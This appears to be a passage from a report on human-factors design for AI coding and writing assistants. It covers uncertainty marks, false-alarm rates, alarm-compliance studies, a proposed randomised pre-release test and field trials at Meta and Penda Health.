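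The same calculation supports reserving friction for serious errors. A security flaw that takes a day to fix would justify several minutes of checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues for adding friction at such points instead of everywhere. Editor developers can't rely on users to slow down by themselves, since Google's programmers were no more selective on high-priority tasks. An editor could require a choice or a test when a suggestion deletes data or handles passwords, and let users accept other suggestions with Tab as usual. It would need to recognise the risky cases reliably, because users might take the absence of an extra step as a sign that the code is safe.

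Buçinca's results also suggest a quicker way to add effort. Showing the suggestion only on request did not differ significantly from making people wait 30 seconds, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference. For sensitive code, an editor could hide the grey text until the user presses a key. This takes a moment and gives people a chance to form their own idea first.

The table compares the methods. The measured times come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.

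| Method | Error it is most likely to catch | Time added | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded hedge | A false statement the reader can look up | 11 to 23 seconds per hedged answer | Whole drafts, with the hedge outside the text |
| Placeholder | One doubtful value that the user knows | A few seconds (estimate) | Dates, names and amounts |
| Alternatives with explanations | A poor choice where the model also considered a better one | About 2 minutes per task | Unfamiliar or security-related code |
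| Suggestion on request | A plausible error the user could avoid alone | A key press, plus time to think | Sensitive code and important replies |
| Required test | Code that gives the wrong result for a known input | Seconds to minutes, depending on the test | Complete functions where errors are costly |

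## False alarms, unmarked errors and testing before release

Highlights, hedges and extra steps all depend on software to pick out doubtful suggestions. Researchers have mostly tested these methods where errors were common, often in half of the answers or more. In daily use most suggestions are right, and when errors are rare, even fairly accurate software will flag more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

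### Why most marks are false alarms

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong. It marks 60% of the wrong ones as uncertain, but also 10% of the right ones. That gives 30 marks on errors and 95 false alarms, so only 24% of the 125 marks are on errors. The other 20 errors are unmarked.

In general, the share of marks that are deserved is:

$$v = \frac{he}{he + f(1-e)}$$

$e$ is the share of suggestions that are wrong, $h$ is the share of wrong suggestions the software marks, and $f$ is the share of correct suggestions it marks. In the table, $h$ stays at 60% and $f$ at 10%, and only $e$ changes.

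| Wrong suggestions in 1,000 | Marks | Deserved marks | Share deserved | Errors without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| 50 | 125 | 30 | 24% | 20 |
| 10 | 105 | 6 | 6% | 4 |

When the model improves from 50 errors to 10, users see nearly as many marks as before, but only 6% of them are on actual errors, which makes the marks easier to ignore. The better model would still leave fewer errors, with only 10 remaining if users ignored every mark, compared with 20 for the weaker model even if users fixed every marked error. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the errors of more capable models are harder to detect, so users may need more help with each one that remains.

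To keep 24% of its marks on wrong suggestions with the better model, the software would have to mark only 2% of right suggestions while still catching 60% of wrong ones. That requires better uncertainty estimates. If the developer only raised the threshold for showing a mark, and the scores followed the normal distributions that d′ assumes, the software would catch about 14% of errors, or one or two of the ten.

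### When a marked suggestion is worth checking

The earlier condition for opening a source applies to marks too, with the share of deserved marks, $v$, as the chance of an error:

$$t < v\,s\,L$$

The table gives $t$, the longest a check can take and still be worthwhile, for three values of $L$, the time lost to an accepted error. The share of errors that a check reveals, $s$, is again assumed to be 80%.

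| Longest worthwhile check | Marked, 50 errors in 1,000 | Unmarked, 50 errors in 1,000 | Marked, 10 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email (an error wastes 5 seconds) | 1 second | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Ordinary code (1 minute) | 12 seconds | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Code that handles passwords (10 minutes) | 115 seconds | 11 seconds | 27 seconds |

The real limits are lower because users reject some errors without help. If users would accept 60% of correct suggestions and 30% of wrong ones, as in the first example, only 14% of the marked suggestions they are about to accept are wrong, and the limit for ordinary code falls from 12 seconds to about 7.

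With the better model, ignoring marks in ordinary code may be sensible, since few checks take under 3 seconds.

### What people do about unreliable alarms

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which here means taking no action when none does. In an editor, compliance is checking or rejecting a marked suggestion, and reliance is accepting an unmarked one without checking. A purely rational user would base compliance on how often marks are justified and reliance on how often unmarked suggestions are right.

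Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how compliance changes when only the number of faults changes. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system checked passing containers while the students did arithmetic on another part of the screen. In every group, the alarm went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. For the 10% group, about one container in 20 was faulty, the same error rate as in the example with 50 wrong suggestions.

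When students couldn't check alarms, the group whose alarms were 10% true ended up responding to only about 16% of them. This cry-wolf effect nearly vanished when students could look up the container's true state, although each check took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. The 10% group then checked almost every alarm and made the right decision 98% of the time. Students whose alarms were 70% true did worse, at 82%, partly because they obeyed more alarms without checking.

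Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect, and the 10% group again ignored most alarms.

These results are encouraging for code, because a programmer can often check a suggestion by running it. But the students' checks always gave the right answer, and the researchers had told them exactly how reliable the alarm was. The main sessions also lasted less than half an hour, so they can't show what people do after months of false alarms.

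The experiment with the third task may be closest to current working conditions. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes per developer at the company rose 51% in a year, mostly because of agents, while the share that received timely review fell. Developers with that much to review may start ignoring marks that they would have checked if they had less to do.

Nobody has established what share of marks must flag real errors for people to keep responding to them. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but much more slowly at 25%. The 24% in the example is just below the rate at which people responded slowly.

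False alarms can also make people perform worse than they would with no alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. For one group, a spoken alert announced all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. These students detected failures less well than students with no alert (d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03). They took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.4 seconds for students whose alert was always right.

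They also followed the target less accurately while the alert was silent, apparently because they kept watching the gauge. An alert that missed 32 of the 40 failures did less harm. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, used eye tracking and found a similar shift of attention when alerts were often false. But Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people trust an alert's silence less.

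The joystick experiment probably overstates the harm to expect from an inline mark. It had only eight students in each group, and a voice that interrupts most trials is far harder to ignore than a faint colour on an eighth of suggestions. More than half of the voice's alerts were true, though, so a mark can cause trouble even when it is right more often than the mark in the example. Google deploys automated checkers to look for faults in its programmers' code only if they have low false-positive rates, and it acts on developers' feedback about them.

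### Greater trust in unmarked text

Marking some items can also make people trust the unmarked ones more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their second experiment, 1,568 Americans said whether they would consider sharing true and false headlines. One group saw no stamps, a second saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines.

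| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing of the headlines it covered by 13.7 percentage points but raised sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. At these rates, stamps reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if more than about 32% of false headlines are stamped. An earlier experiment with 5,271 people and a less noticeable warning found smaller effects in the same directions.

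If users responded to marks on suggestions in the same way, the mark in the example would still help, preventing about four acceptances among the 30 marked errors and causing about one among the 20 unmarked ones. But the software that avoided false alarms by marking only 14% of errors would fall below the 32% limit and cause more acceptances of errors than it prevented. A developer therefore can't fix a mark that gives too many false alarms just by showing it less often.

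The effect on code may be smaller. Pennycook's participants judged headlines without looking anything up, whereas programmers can test the code they accept. The researchers had also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, which gave them some reason to trust the rest. In Vasconcelos's experiment, some programmers assumed that unhighlighted code was correct, yet they did not edit it noticeably less. Unflagged errors in text are more worrying, because the stronger writers in the spell-checker experiment missed about twice as many of them with the checker on.

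Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect because people could see that an unstamped headline had not been checked. The share who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%. A code editor can't verify most suggestions, but it could show "tests passed" on those it has run. Users would then accept fewer good suggestions that lack this label, since people became less willing to share true headlines without a stamp.

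A similar problem arises when a label describes something other than whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts with pictures, some of them labelled as AI-made. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI pictures, but they also reduced belief in true claims illustrated with labelled pictures and increased belief in false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Readers may likewise mistake highlights based on generation probability for judgments about correctness.

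Telling users about these risks is unlikely to be enough. Alberdi (2009) reviews the errors people make when an alerting system stays silent, and warns that the usual remedies of training and new procedures do not address all the causes.

### A test before release

Developers should start testing an uncertainty mark before users see it. For a few weeks, the software calculates the marks but hides them. The developer then takes a sample of suggestions and uses tests and expert reviewers to decide which were wrong, without telling the reviewers which ones the software marked. This shows how often suggestions are wrong in normal use and what share of the marked ones are wrong. The sample must contain a few hundred errors to be useful. With only 10 errors, an estimate that the software marks 60% of them could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

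Natural errors may be too rare to show how users respond, so the developer next plants more. These should resemble the natural ones and include omissions, such as a missing special case. The software should decide whether to mark each planted error, because marks placed by hand would be unrealistically accurate. Any planted error that a user accepts must be removed before the code runs or the email is sent.

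Planted errors also make the mark seem more reliable than it is. If a tool makes 10 errors in every 1,000 suggestions and the developer adds 10 more, the share of marks that fall on errors rises from 6% to 11%. Manzey's students changed their behaviour in response to that share, so it is better to plant a few errors for each of many users than many for a few.

The developer then randomly assigns users to see no mark, the real mark or a random mark. The random mark appears as often as the real one but is unrelated to errors. Comparing the real mark with no mark gives its total effect. Comparing the real mark with the random one separates the effect of the information in the mark from that of a general reminder to be careful. Such a reminder seems to have helped people in Kim's experiment with random hedges. Colleagues who review one another's code should be in the same group, or the marks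 one person sees will affect another's results.

For every group, the developer records how often users accept right and wrong suggestions, how long they take, and what they or their reviewers correct over the following month. The software should keep calculating the real marks for users who don't see them, so that the developer can compare the errors the real marks miss with the same kinds of error in the other groups. Logs of users' actions can help explain the results. Liu and colleagues found that people who kept more planted misinformation tended to copy whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's answers, while more careful users read the task first and edited what they pasted.

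The test should run for at least four weeks, with separate results for each week. A new mark may attract attention at first and lose it once users have seen enough false alarms.

### How many users the test needs

To compare two acceptance rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs roughly this many decisions about wrong suggestions:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold if every decision is independent. But one user's decisions tend to be alike, so the developer multiplies $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wrong suggestions each user sees and $\rho$ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike one person's decisions are.

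The table assumes that $\rho$ is 0.1 and that each user sees 10 wrong suggestions, four of which the real mark misses.

| Question | Over-acceptance rates compared | Decisions per group | After allowing for repeated decisions | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the real mark beat no mark? | 20% and 30% | 290 | 552 | 56 |
| Does the real mark beat the random mark? | 20% and 27% | 572 | 1,087 | 109 |
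| Do users accept more unmarked errors? | 35% and 30% | 1,374 | 1,786 | 447 |

A test with 60 users in each group could show that the mark works overall and still miss a rise in accepted unmarked errors. Answering all three questions takes about 1,340 users. If each user sees 50 suggestions a day and 1% are wrong, each will need 20 working days to see 10 errors.

The test also needs many different errors. If everyone saw the same 10, one unusually obvious error could distort the result. Pennycook and colleagues originally planned to average each person's ratings, but realised this could bias the results, so they allowed for differences between headlines as well as between people.

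### Results that should stop a release

The developer should set limits before the test starts, since it is tempting to excuse a bad result after months of work.

| Result | Why it should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Users accept as many errors in total as without a mark | The mark fails at its main purpose, perhaps because users trust unmarked errors more |
| The real mark does no better than the random one | Users gain nothing from where the mark appears |
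| Users reject more right suggestions and d′ does not rise | The mark only makes people more cautious |
| The benefit has gone by the last week | Users have learned to ignore the mark |
| Serious errors increase while the average improves | A few bad errors can outweigh many small gains |

A mark can fail this test even if users work faster with it. *HoT* (2025) had people check AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights on the facts each answer used. With highlights, they decided about 15 seconds faster and were better at confirming right answers, but they were worse at recognising wrong ones, which they caught only about 55% of the time. These highlights showed supporting facts instead of doubt, but a company that tested only for speed would have released them.

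Monitoring has to continue after release because every new model changes the error rate, and therefore the share of marks that flag real errors. For automated code warnings, companies often track the fix rate, which is how often a warning leads to a code change. According to Amazon's *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a low fix rate means that a warning is often false or that developers can't act on it. The fix rate doesn't cover errors without a warning, so reviewers still need to label a fresh sample from time to time.

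### Field trials that come close

Meta has a tool that writes a code change in response to a reviewer's comment, and the programmer who wrote the original code can accept the change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a five-week randomised trial of the tool, run in late 2024 with a rule for stopping. Code spent 5.5% longer in review when reviewers could see the AI's changes, so Meta withdrew the tool and investigated. Reviewers had felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's.

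Meta then collapsed the AI's changes on the reviewers' screens and ran a second trial for nearly four weeks. Review time no longer rose significantly, and programmers applied the changes about as often as before (10.5% of the comments that called for a change, compared with 10.7%). The trials did not measure how many of the applied changes were wrong. The extra review time may have included useful checking, so a limit on time alone could lead a company to remove a working safeguard.

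*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) measured errors directly in a trial covering 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, carried out the trial with OpenAI. About half of the 106 clinicians had a tool that reviewed their notes and decisions as they worked. It showed a green tick if it found no concern, a yellow bell that they could open or ignore, and a red pop-up that they had to read before continuing.

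Independent doctors found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits that first produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some of the problems. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

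Penda had to adjust the alerts repeatedly to keep clinicians from ignoring them. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in a patient's history, so the team loosened that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. In testing, dismissing one alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. An earlier tool that gave advice only on request had reached about 60% of visits.

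Penda's tool marked clinicians' own work, so the trial doesn't show how marks affect acceptance of AI suggestions. The trial also had no group with random alerts, and the green tick could have reassured clinicians about errors that the tool missed. But a similar design would suit AI-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians at only some clinics would see marks on the drafts, and independent doctors would count the errors in the replies that clinicians at all the clinics sent.
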